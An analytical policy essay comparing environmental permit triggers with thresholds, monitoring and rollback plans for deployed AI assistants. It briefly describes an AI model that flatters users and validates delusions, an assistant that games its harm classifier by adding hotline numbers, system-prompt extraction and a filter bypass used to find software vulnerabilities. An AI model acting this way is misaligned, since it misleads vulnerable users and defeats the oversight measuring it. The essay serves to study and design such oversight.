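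That is enough for the harm in this example but useless for a rare catastrophe. Suppose an assistant has a billion conversations a week and gives real help to someone planning a mass killing in one of every 100 million. That would be ten such conversations a week, but a weekly sample of a million would include one only about once in two years. Ruling out that rate would require checking 300 million conversations and finding no such case, assuming perfect detection, or 500 million with a *g* of 0.6.

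OpenAI similarly acknowledges that its simulations can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on adversarial testing for rarer failures. If a single occurrence would be a disaster, counting occurrences comes too late to prevent it, so the protection has to come from safeguards put in place before release.

### Actions and deadlines

Delay is expensive at this scale. At 35 harmful conversations per million and a billion conversations a week, each day adds 5,000. The company therefore registers three levels of response:

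| Level | What sets it off | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 17 finds in a week (28 per million) | Stop moving users to the new version and double the sample | 3 days |
| Red | 21 finds in a week (35 per million) | Send every conversation with signs of a crisis to a more cautious version | 24 hours |
| Second red | Another red within eight weeks | Withdraw the new version, or if the old one is no safer, limit both to replies written by clinicians when a user is in crisis | 3 days |

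The yellow level uses an α′ of 0.1, so it fires on weaker evidence than the red level. At a true rate of 30 per million, yellow fires in 62 percent of weeks and red in 27 percent. Yellow also fires in 10 percent of weeks when the assistant is exactly at the ceiling. That many false alarms would be intolerable if yellow meant withdrawing the product, but it means pausing a rollout, which does the company little harm.

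None of this requires new technology. OpenAI already sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI's monitoring of the model's internal use alerts staff who can stop the model's work. The invented company adds a promise to act at a specific number.

The plan also has to bar the AI company from raising its ceiling in response to a crossed threshold. Dalthorp and Huso list raising the permitted number of deaths as one possible response when a wind farm's rate trigger fires, as long as the operator offsets the extra deaths. Protecting bats elsewhere may make up for those deaths, but an AI company can't offset harm this way, because helping one user in crisis doesn't compensate another.

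### Lifting the restriction

Suppose the more cautious version halves the rate of harmful conversations. As with curtailment, the company must then show that the rate under the restriction is below 10 per million, half the ceiling. It registers a reversion trigger that requires 90 percent confidence, which it would meet with 17 or fewer finds in four million conversations over four weeks.

An assistant whose rate would return to 10 per million without the restriction has a 94 percent chance of passing, and one whose rate would return to exactly 20 has about a 9 percent chance. A wind farm can take years to pass a similar test, so the AI company has much less reason than the wind farm's operator to complain that a restriction will last forever.

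The calculation assumes that the cautious version halves the harm. The company can check this by lifting the restriction for a random 5 percent of users first, much as SeaGen's regulator shortened the shutdown distance in stages.

### Registering the plan

Before release, the company lodges the plan with a third party. The plan has to include:

- the definition of a harmful conversation and the instructions for clinicians;
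- the classifier and the method of drawing the sample;
- the ceiling, the prior, each α′ and the rule for estimating *g*;
- the actions, their deadlines and the reversion trigger.

OpenAI took a step toward such a trigger when it pre-registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of bad behavior. But it named no outside body that held the forecasts, and it didn't commit to any action based on them. Without that commitment, a company can publish an accurate forecast of harm and then do nothing when the harm occurs.

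The third party in this design stores the document, keeps the planted transcripts secret, receives each week's count when the company does, and publishes any count that crosses a threshold. An evaluator with access like METR's at Anthropic could do this, but only if the company has no right to delay or redact the count.

Outsiders without such access could make only a rough check. OpenAI tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could predict rates of bad behavior in real use. About 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. If a company reported 10 harmful conversations per million, a WildChat estimate could expose a true rate in the thousands, but it could not show whether the rate was above or below 20 per million.

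The company will want to improve its classifier, but OpenAI warns that such improvements may make its own future measurements incomparable with past ones. The plan should require the company to run the old and new classifiers side by side, with fresh planted transcripts, before it switches. Updates to the assistant cause a larger problem, because each one may change the rate that the company is monitoring.

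### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for advanced AI models. A dynamic safety case links its claims to indicators that the company keeps measuring. When an indicator crosses a set level, someone has to review the claims that depend on it.

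For the invented assistant, the main claim would be that it stays below 20 harmful conversations per million. That claim depends on others, such as the claim that monitoring finds about 60 percent of harmful conversations. Suppose *g* falls to 0.3 in the next planted trial because users have adopted new slang. The weekly count would fall too, and the assistant would look safer. A trigger based only on the count would not fire, but the safety case would show at once that a supporting claim had failed.

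However, a safety case doesn't usually specify what happens after the review, so it may lead only to more study, as on the Columbia River. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) similarly complains that AI monitoring often ends in a report and leaves the deployment unchanged. Alsayed, who works for an AI assurance firm, proposes defined states of escalation and a new assessment after each fix, mainly for fairness problems in systems such as facial recognition. The invented company could combine the two approaches by giving *g* its own trigger. If *g* falls below 0.4, the company has to stop the rollout until the monitoring works again.

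### Objections

A company that knows what the classifier looks for can train its assistant to satisfy it. The assistant might add a hotline number to every sad conversation and still go along with a user's delusions. Clinicians who read whole conversations would catch some of this, but only in conversations that the classifier flags, so they should also read some that it nearly flagged. Stamatis and colleagues did this with 318 conversations and found no missed failures, though the true rate could still be up to about 0.9 percent. Planting secret transcripts would also help, if the third party replaces them regularly. These measures make cheating harder, but a determined company could probably still deceive the third party for a while, because it controls the data.

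Privacy is a more difficult objection because the monitoring exposes people at their most vulnerable. Each week, two strangers would read a conversation from each of more than 1,000 users, and nearly all of those conversations would turn out to be harmless. The analysis could be fully automated. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude using a method designed to protect privacy. Anthropic reports that about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That rate, roughly 770 per million, is almost 40 times the invented ceiling, but it rests on an AI system's judgment of "potential". A company would want people to confirm such judgments before restricting its product because of them.

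The clinicians could instead read a random quarter of the flagged conversations. This would expose about 250 users a week instead of 1,000, but reduce *g* from 0.6 to 0.15. The red trigger would then fire at eight finds, which implies 53 harmful conversations per million instead of 35. Users might reasonably prefer either arrangement. The company should at least tell them which one it has chosen and remove identifying details before anyone reads a conversation.

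Critics could also say that a ceiling gives the company permission to do harm. With a billion conversations a week, a ceiling of 20 per million would allow 20,000 harmful conversations a week, and few executives would want to defend that number in public. The ceiling could also come up in court. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) notes that a California court has combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. A plaintiff in such a case could present a published ceiling as proof that the company expected people to get hurt.

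It is reasonable to worry that a published ceiling licenses harm, since an incidental take permit does, but the harm would still occur if the company published no ceiling. The registered plan should state that the company remains liable for each case, even when the count is below the ceiling, and that a single very serious reply requires an investigation whatever the weekly count. The ceiling should also fall as the technology improves. The old version's rate is already 10 per million, so the company would struggle to justify allowing its successor to do twice as much harm for long.

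Kolt and colleagues' case for open-ended standards applies here too, because the invented trigger is narrow. It would not fire if an assistant gave dangerous medical advice or slowly isolated lonely users from their friends. Kolt and colleagues would also have regulators act early, for instance by tightening a safety standard after interim results from adversarial testing. A company that waited for 21 confirmed finds in every case would often act too late.

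The trigger sets only the minimum that the company must do, so the company or a regulator can still act sooner or do more. The yellow level also follows part of Kolt and colleagues' advice by calling for a modest precaution on weak evidence. Discretion to do less is riskier, because an executive who is free to dismiss 21 finds as a probable fluke will have a commercial reason to do so. The registered plan takes that decision away from the executive.

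## What if the model changes before the monitoring reports?

A wind turbine can run for the whole of a 30-year permit with little change, so a three-year average of bat deaths still applies to the turbine when the average is calculated. An AI provider may replace its model many times in three years, and may change the instructions, tools and filters around it even more often. If a trigger takes a long time to fire, the version that caused the harm may no longer be in use by then.

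### How often models change

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which the company might retire each of its current models. For recent models, that date appears to be exactly one year after release, so the list also shows how quickly each model followed the last. These are the recent models in the Opus line:

| Model | Apparent release date | Days until the next Opus |
|---|---|---|
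| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 60 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | – |

The average gap is 57 days. Companies that build products on these models can keep using an old version for a while, but Opus 4.1 lasted only 12 months and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI's models have similar lifetimes. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that relays a company email, lists a March 2025 model for shutdown in July 2026.

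When a model gets a new name, customers can at least tell that it has changed. ChatGPT's users did not have that signal when OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o, then the default model, without renaming it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

### What an update does to a trigger

Even an update that improves the model makes the baseline out of date. If the hypothetical chat assistant from the previous section improved as much as ChatGPT did in 2025, by 65 to 80 percent, its rate would fall from 10 harmful conversations per million to between 2 and 3.5. The rate could then more than double without passing the old baseline. Test scores don't reliably show whether the baseline has risen or fallen, as the conflicting results for GPT-5.1 Instant suggest.

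Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company compares each version only with the one before it, and every update makes harmful replies 10 percent more common. Eight weeks of monitoring would usually miss a change that small. After six updates, or about a year at the pace of Opus releases, the rate would be 77 percent higher (1.1<sup>6</sup> = 1.77). The company could catch this by comparing every new version with the original, as long as the original still exists. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to a model for comparative studies when it is retired. But it has promised to preserve the models' parameters, so it could still run an old version on a sample of recent conversations.

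Pooling the counts from different versions can hide a bad one. The invented company finds 60 percent of harmful conversations, and its trigger fires at 65 finds over four pooled weeks. Suppose the old version runs for three weeks at 12 harmful conversations per million, and its replacement runs for the fourth at 45. The company should expect about 49 finds, so the trigger will almost certainly not fire, even though the new version does more than twice the permitted harm. A separate test of the fourth week would have about a 90 percent chance of firing.

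Starting a new count for each version avoids this problem but gives the provider a way to avoid a withdrawal. The invented company must withdraw its new version if the red trigger fires twice within eight weeks. If every update reset the count, the company could release a minor update in week seven, and an earlier red would no longer count. This could happen unintentionally, because a normal release schedule would have the same effect.

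Restarting the count also leaves too little time to detect rare harms. Suppose the company sets a ceiling of one per million for some rarer harm and keeps the same sample, detection probability and false alarm rate. This table shows its chance of catching a version that does twice the permitted harm:

| Time on one version | Finds expected at the ceiling | Finds needed to fire | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
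|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 4.8 | 11 | 37% |
| 26 weeks | 15.6 | 26 | 85% |
| 52 weeks | 31.2 | 45 | 99% |

If successors came out as often as new Opus models do, most such versions would be replaced before the trigger fired. The company could sample ten times as many conversations, but it would then need about 85 full-time clinicians to read the flagged ones.

A provider can also change a service without changing the model. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and a few new sentences there can alter its tone for everyone. A new tool might let the assistant search the web or remember past conversations. A looser filter lets through replies that an earlier one blocked. Any of these changes could raise the rate of harm, but none of them would set off a trigger based only on the model's version number.

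Users change as well. In 2025 OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A shift like that can raise the number of harmful conversations even if the model answers as before. The comparison group accounts for this shift, but people also adapt to the version they use. They may learn which phrases get past its filters, or confide in it more because it seems warm. The estimate of the version's harm should include these effects, which take time to appear. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's stored memories of a user made it more sycophantic in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory did so in general. A test account opened the day before release would have too few memories to show this effect.

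### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI says the model's replies validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the chatbot praised almost any idea a user proposed and supported delusions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

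The problem arose in the last stage of training, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's replies and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

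OpenAI had evaluated the combined model before release, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model on the strength of the favorable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

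The withdrawal was much quicker than any environmental remedy described so far:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25:** It completed the rollout and began two days of monitoring early use and feedback.
- **Sunday, April 27:** It concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday, April 28:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
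- **Tuesday, April 29:** Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it explained too little about them in its release notes. Outsiders had to investigate themselves. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and compared them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the magazine that the behavior contradicted OpenAI's published specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

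OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to try some updates with volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. Its most important promise was to block a release over behavior problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Later that year it published A/B results on mental-health conversations for GPT-5.1, the kind of measurement it had lacked in April.

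The old GPT-4o stayed in use and attracted a devoted following. When OpenAI planned to end developers' access to a version of it in February 2026, some users campaigned to keep it. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign was itself a symptom of how good the model had become at catering to people's preferences. This claim is hard to test, since people also grow attached to products that are good for them. But a provider that waits a year to withdraw a harmful version may face opposition that OpenAI did not face when it acted after four days.

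A numeric trigger probably would not have prevented the release or sped up the rollback, because OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy for which to set a threshold. OpenAI relied on judgment to withdraw the update, which worked well that weekend, but it had also relied on judgment to release it. A cruder commitment might have helped with the release. OpenAI could have agreed beforehand that if two expert testers reported something wrong, it would delay the update until someone had designed a test for the problem. It later made a similar promise to act on qualitative signals but didn't specify how many warnings are enough, so a future team could overrule its testers again.

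### Attaching the trigger to the service

Attaching the trigger to the service is one way to stop updates from erasing the evidence. A wind permit covers the whole farm, and replacing the blades doesn't cancel the deaths already counted. For the invented assistant, the service would include everything that shapes a reply, meaning the model, system prompt, tools, filters and any stored memories. The company would log each change to these parts without restarting the count.

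The company would still need to test each new version separately, because a continuous count can hide a bad week. Together, the two tests would cover the main ways of missing harm, since the version test catches a sudden jump and the continuous count catches a rare harm that persists across several versions.

A company that has crossed a red threshold may fairly argue that its next update fixes the problem. The plan can allow for this without erasing the company's record. The company could release the update, but the restriction would stay in place until it passed the reversion test, which requires four weeks of low counts. The plan also needs a rule for renamed products, or a company could escape its record by launching the same assistant under a new name. If the company moves existing users to the new product automatically, the old count should move with them.

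The service count has a drawback for honest developers. A company that replaced a poor version with an excellent one would carry the old harm in its record for months. This seems acceptable if the count leads only to closer monitoring. Severe actions such as withdrawal should depend on evidence about the version in use, because it would be perverse to withdraw an excellent version over its predecessor's record.

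### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a formal procedure for software that keeps changing. A manufacturer normally needs new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If it includes a predetermined change control plan in its original application and the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan for an AI device should have three parts:

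1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them; and
3. an assessment of their effects, which covers both benefits and risks.

For example, a plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanner models, provided the new version still finds at least 90 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. Teaching the software to find tumors would be outside the plan and require a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarized the guidance, stress that the manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as authorized. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the FDA also expects a plan to include only a "limited number" of specific changes.

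The law also guards against the slow drift described above. Manufacturers often win clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA explains that if the older device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version before any changes under the plan. A series of small declines therefore can't lower the standard for the next device. A plan for a chat assistant could borrow this rule and require every update to match the original release.

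Other parts of the procedure would be harder to borrow. The stroke software has one task, and its manufacturer can list the changes it expects to make. An update to a general assistant combines many small adjustments to training and may affect its replies on any subject. A plan could instead set limits on results, allowing the company to change anything as long as the new version kept its forecast rate of harmful replies below 12 per million and passed a list of other tests. But OpenAI's update passed its tests because none of them measured sycophancy. Advance approval also requires an authority that can refuse it, and no US agency has that power over general-purpose chatbots.

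### Two rulings on changing course

American courts have had to decide how far an agency can depart from its original plan before it must study the effects again. The US Army Corps of Engineers runs the dams on the Missouri River. Wildlife officials wanted it to release extra water from Gavins Point Dam each spring, mainly because a natural rise in the river prompts the endangered pallid sturgeon to spawn. In 2004 the Corps published an environmental impact statement that analyzed several versions of this "spring rise", but adopted a plan without one. Two years later it added two releases a year, in March and May. The state of Missouri, which feared flooding downstream, argued that the Corps needed a new impact statement.

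Chief Judge Loken (2008) ruled for the Corps in *In re Operation of the Missouri River System Litigation*, reasoning that an agency may adopt an option it previously rejected if it has already studied the relevant effects. None of the versions in the 2004 statement had two releases a year, but the Corps had written a shorter assessment comparing the new plan with those versions on 15 criteria, including flood control and fish habitat. The Corps found that the new plan's effects fell within the range it had studied. The planned releases were also well within the dam's normal operation since 1967.

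The Bureau of Land Management lost a similar argument over the red tree vole, a rodent that spotted owls eat. Under a 2001 revision of the Northwest Forest Plan, the bureau had to search for voles before logging and leave a ten-acre buffer around each vole site. The plan also provided for annual reviews that could change a species' protection. After the first review, the bureau dropped the searches in the central part of the vole's range, and in 2003 it removed the vole from the program there. It did no new environmental analysis, arguing that the plan had anticipated such changes.

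A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Klamath Siskiyou Wildlands Center v. Boody* (Nelson, 2006) and blocked two timber sales. The impact statement behind the plan had rejected nearly the same reduction in protection as too risky for the vole. It had also said that a sound decision would take more than five years of data, but the first downgrade came within months. The bureau pointed out that 80 percent of its data was new, but the court saw this as a reason to require fresh analysis. Otherwise, an agency could avoid review forever by writing a plan that "contemplates" almost any change. Ruhl and Fischman conclude that an agency can't rely on an earlier study when it revises a fundamental standard of its plan.

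An AI developer's plan could make the same distinction. Suppose the invented company has tested its assistant with and without web search and with two different crisis filters. It could switch among these setups after a short check, as the Corps did. It would need a full evaluation and a new baseline before it let the assistant remember users for the first time, or removed a filter despite tests showing that this was dangerous. Reducing the monitoring should also count as a fundamental change, because every later decision relies on monitoring.

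The comparison has a weakness, because it is harder to define a range for a model's behavior than for a river's flow. The Corps could describe much of its change with a few quantities, such as the peak release, and check them against almost forty years of records from the same dam. An AI developer can't assume that two tested changes together will behave like either one alone. In April 2025, several changes that each looked harmless combined to produce a harmful model. The Corps also spent more than fourteen years on its impact statement, while a developer on the Opus schedule would have about eight weeks. In its short check, the developer therefore has to test the complete updated service, even if it has already tested every part.

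A plan for AI could also let a provider tighten a safeguard immediately and test it within a few days, but require a test before the provider loosens one. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt was an emergency measure, and waiting for a full evaluation would have prolonged the harm. The test after tightening should still be required, because even a stricter safeguard can do harm, for instance if the assistant starts refusing to talk to people in crisis.

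### Faster repair

Developers can reply that rapid updating is an advantage. OpenAI reduced the effects of its bad update within about three days of the first release and had largely reversed it within five. Southern California Edison, by contrast, began testing its artificial reef in 1999 and is still far short of the kelp it is required to provide. The provider of a hosted model can replace it for every user in about a day, but ecologists can't replace a forest or a fish population that quickly.

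This is a strong argument for harms that appear quickly. Once a company can repair a model fast, most of the remaining harm comes from slow monitoring, so the company should put its effort there. Suppose a new version of the invented assistant causes 25 more harmful conversations per million than the ceiling allows, across a billion conversations a week. If the company takes seven days to notice and one day to withdraw the version, there will be about 28,600 excess harmful conversations. Withdrawing the version instantly would prevent only 3,600 of them, while noticing in two days instead of seven would prevent about 17,900.

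Rolling back the model doesn't undo harm already done to its users. Someone who stopped taking medication or quit a job on the chatbot's advice is no better off when the old version returns. A rollback also requires a safe earlier version that the company can still run, so a developer should not retire the old version until the new one has passed its tests.

The reply is weakest for harms that build up slowly. If people become dependent on an assistant over six months, they may have used three or four versions by the time anyone can measure the effect. Going back one version would probably not help, and monitoring might never show which version caused the harm. The company could keep a small random group of volunteers on a single version for a year and compare them with everyone else. Those volunteers would miss improvements, including some that make the assistant safer. The company could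 give them only urgent safety fixes, although each fix would make the comparison less clear.

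## What if the model spreads and cannot be recalled?

A provider can replace a bad version within a day only if it runs every copy. Unlike a wind farm, which stays where it is built, an AI model can spread. People can adopt a hosted model, which remains under its developer's control. They can also copy an open-weight model or distill a model, which means training another model on its outputs, and the developer controls neither the copy nor the distilled model.

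### How fast models spread

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. By November 2 it had 1.2 billion, a figure the research firm Sacra attributes to OpenAI's Adam Fry. At that pace, the number of users doubles about every 20 months. A new version spreads much faster because it goes to people who already use ChatGPT. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 took two days to roll out.

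Open-weight models spread as files. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes the 3 billion as the total to date across all platforms, and gives about 2 billion downloads for 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Downloads overstate the number of people involved because an automated system may download the same file many times.

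Derivatives, the modified versions that other people make and share, are a better indication of how far a model has spread. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on its site, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. That is roughly 40,000 new versions over the period, and any of them may lack the original's safeguards. Many of the most popular models come from outside the United States and Europe. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that downloads of Chinese open models had overtaken those of American ones by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026.

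Nobody can count distillation directly, so the figures come from accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. They allegedly used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach.

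Three US security agencies made similar accusations in September. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models. If Fable 5 contributed to K3, the copying was quick, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 20 days before Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 17.

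### What a developer can take back

Fable 5 is also a good example of a recall. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, with strong filters against its use for hacking. It gave a version with fewer filters, Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on June 12 to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

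Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the filters and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

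Customers had only three days to become dependent on Fable 5, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Withdrawing a model after a year could be much harder. OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses, and some may have built products around one model's particular behavior. Developers should therefore name a substitute in the trigger plan and test it before release. Anthropic already uses a substitute for single requests, sending those that Fable 5's filters block to the older Opus 4.8.

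After publishing a model's weights, a developer can take down its own download page and offer a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. DeepSeek releases its open weights mainly under the MIT license, which has few restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The size of the largest models limits their spread. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Kimi K3 needs so much computing capacity that Moonshot ran short and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling it. Few people could run such a model at home, so most would use a hosting company, which a regulator could order to stop. This limit weakens as people make smaller derivatives.

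Permanence also benefits users. The order that took Fable 5 away overnight could not have disabled an open model running on a business's own computers.

Distillation makes the release of even a hosted model partly irreversible, because withdrawing the original has no effect on models already trained on its answers. A distilled model may also lack the original's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports White House official Michael Kratsios's warning that distillation can strip away guardrails, though he was referring to those meant to keep answers neutral and truthful. Uren expects US countermeasures to have little effect, because a profitable gray market already sells access to American models in China. He thinks the suspension of Fable 5 probably would have stopped distillation, but only because it stopped everyone from using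 the model.

| Kind of spread | What the developer can still do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of a hosted model | Withdraw or replace it for everyone | Harm already done, and customers who relied on it |
| Copying of open weights | Stop offering the files and publish a safer version | Existing copies and derivatives |
| Distillation | Close accounts or withdraw the original | Models already trained on its outputs |

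### The cost of delay

Suppose the number of people exposed to a harmful model doubles every month. If the developer takes two months to detect the harm and another month to respond, exposure will be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large by the time it acts. In general, a delay of *t* multiplies exposure by 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>, where *d* is the doubling time:

| Doubling time | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
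|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 months (ChatGPT's recent pace) | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

If exposure doubles monthly and harm is proportional to exposure, the last month of a three-month delay accounts for 57 percent of the harm, so responding one month sooner would prevent more than half of it. Such growth can't last, because three more doublings would give ChatGPT more users than there are people. The top row describes a new product or a newly published model, about which the developer also has the least evidence.

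A trigger therefore has to fire well before the spread reaches the developer's limit. With a three-month delay and monthly doubling, it must fire at 10,000 people to limit exposure to 80,000.

The trigger for the invented chat assistant doesn't allow for this, because it limits only the rate of harm. If the rate stayed at 20 harmful conversations per million while traffic grew from 10 million to 80 million conversations a week, harmful conversations would rise from 200 to 1,600 a week without crossing the threshold. A product that is still spreading also needs a cap on its number of users, which the company can raise only after good monitoring results, much as the New Zealand salmon farms could increase their feed only in stages.

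Because of this kind of growth, Kolt and colleagues argue that delay can multiply harm, while the cost of safeguards is only additive. They compare the problem to a pandemic. Border closures work best before the disease has spread, when officials know little about it, and may no longer work once the evidence is complete. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as knowledge improves.

An example with invented costs shows how little certainty early action may require. A guardrail costs 1 unit a month. If the model is dangerous, it does harm at a rate of 1 unit a month at first, and that rate doubles every month. The guardrail would prevent all of this harm. The developer can add it now or wait until researchers know whether the model is dangerous:

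| Months until researchers know | Cost of guardrail | Harm without it, if the model is dangerous | Guardrail is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| 6 | 6 | 91 | 7% |
| 12 | 12 | about 5,900 | 0.2% |

Critics object that precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. Benefits can spread along with harms, so if the precaution is to withhold a useful model altogether, the lost benefits may double every month too. A longer wait for evidence then no longer strengthens the case for caution. The argument about multiplying harms therefore supports guardrails that impose little burden much better than it supports bans. With open weights, developers have a separate reason to wait, because they can still publish the weights later but can't recall them once they are published.

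The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a precaution can have downsides, since users lost the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, the suspension prevented little. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government did not include specific details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders had none to weigh against Anthropic's account.

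Anthropic also points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into an attack?
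- How easily can someone find it?

A government could use a score on this scale as a trigger threshold. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A developer can do that for a model it hosts, but once it has published a model's weights, it can only offer a new version.

### Early detection and rapid response

Ecologists face a similar problem with invasive species, which people bring to a new region, where they spread and do damage. The usual strategy is early detection and rapid response. Biologists watch the places where new species are likely to arrive and try to remove a harmful one while it still occupies a small area. They don't wait to measure its full effects, because by then removal may be impossible.

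In 1984 a patch of an aquarium strain of the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia*, about one square meter in area, was growing in the sea below the Oceanographic Museum of Monaco. By 1989 it covered about a hectare. The biologist Alexandre Meinesz called for action, but scientists and officials argued over where it had come from and how much harm it would do. By the end of 2000 it had colonized about 131 square kilometers off six countries. Its area had doubled about every seven months on average, so even a few months' delay mattered in the early years. Nobody could have counted on the seaweed's later retreat along much of the French coast, which biologists don't fully understand.

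In June 2000, divers checking eelgrass found the same strain in a lagoon near San Diego, and it soon turned up in a harbor farther north. Treatment began 17 days after the first discovery. Crews covered the patches with tarpaulins and put chlorine underneath. The divers kept searching for years after they stopped finding the seaweed, and officials declared it eradicated in 2006. The work cost about $7 million.

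California could act quickly partly because people already knew from the Mediterranean what harm the seaweed could do. The United States had banned the strain in 1999, so nobody had to prove again that it was dangerous.

Many invasions also go unnoticed for a long time. The ecologist Ingo Kowarik found that woody plants introduced to Brandenburg, Germany, took an average of 147 years to start spreading in the wild. Some species spread only after the climate or land use changes, but ordinary population growth can also cause a delay. If a species starts from one plant, doubles every year, and is noticed only when there are about 1,000, it goes unnoticed for ten years and then adds another 1,000 plants in the eleventh.

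A published model could have a similar lag. It might do little harm for months, until someone trains away its refusals or discovers a new way to misuse it, so little harm in the first month is weak evidence that the model is safe.

The comparison with invasive species does not hold for eradication. California's divers had two small bodies of water to search, whereas copies of a model can sit on private computers anywhere, and one surviving copy is enough to replace all the rest. Once a model has spread, people have to act on its surroundings instead. For example, if people start using an open model to attack a certain kind of software, the model's developer can warn the software's makers and ask hosting companies to block requests to use the model that way. Similarly, when an invasive species is too widespread to remove, biologists protect the most valuable habitats from it.

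### Releasing modified organisms step by step

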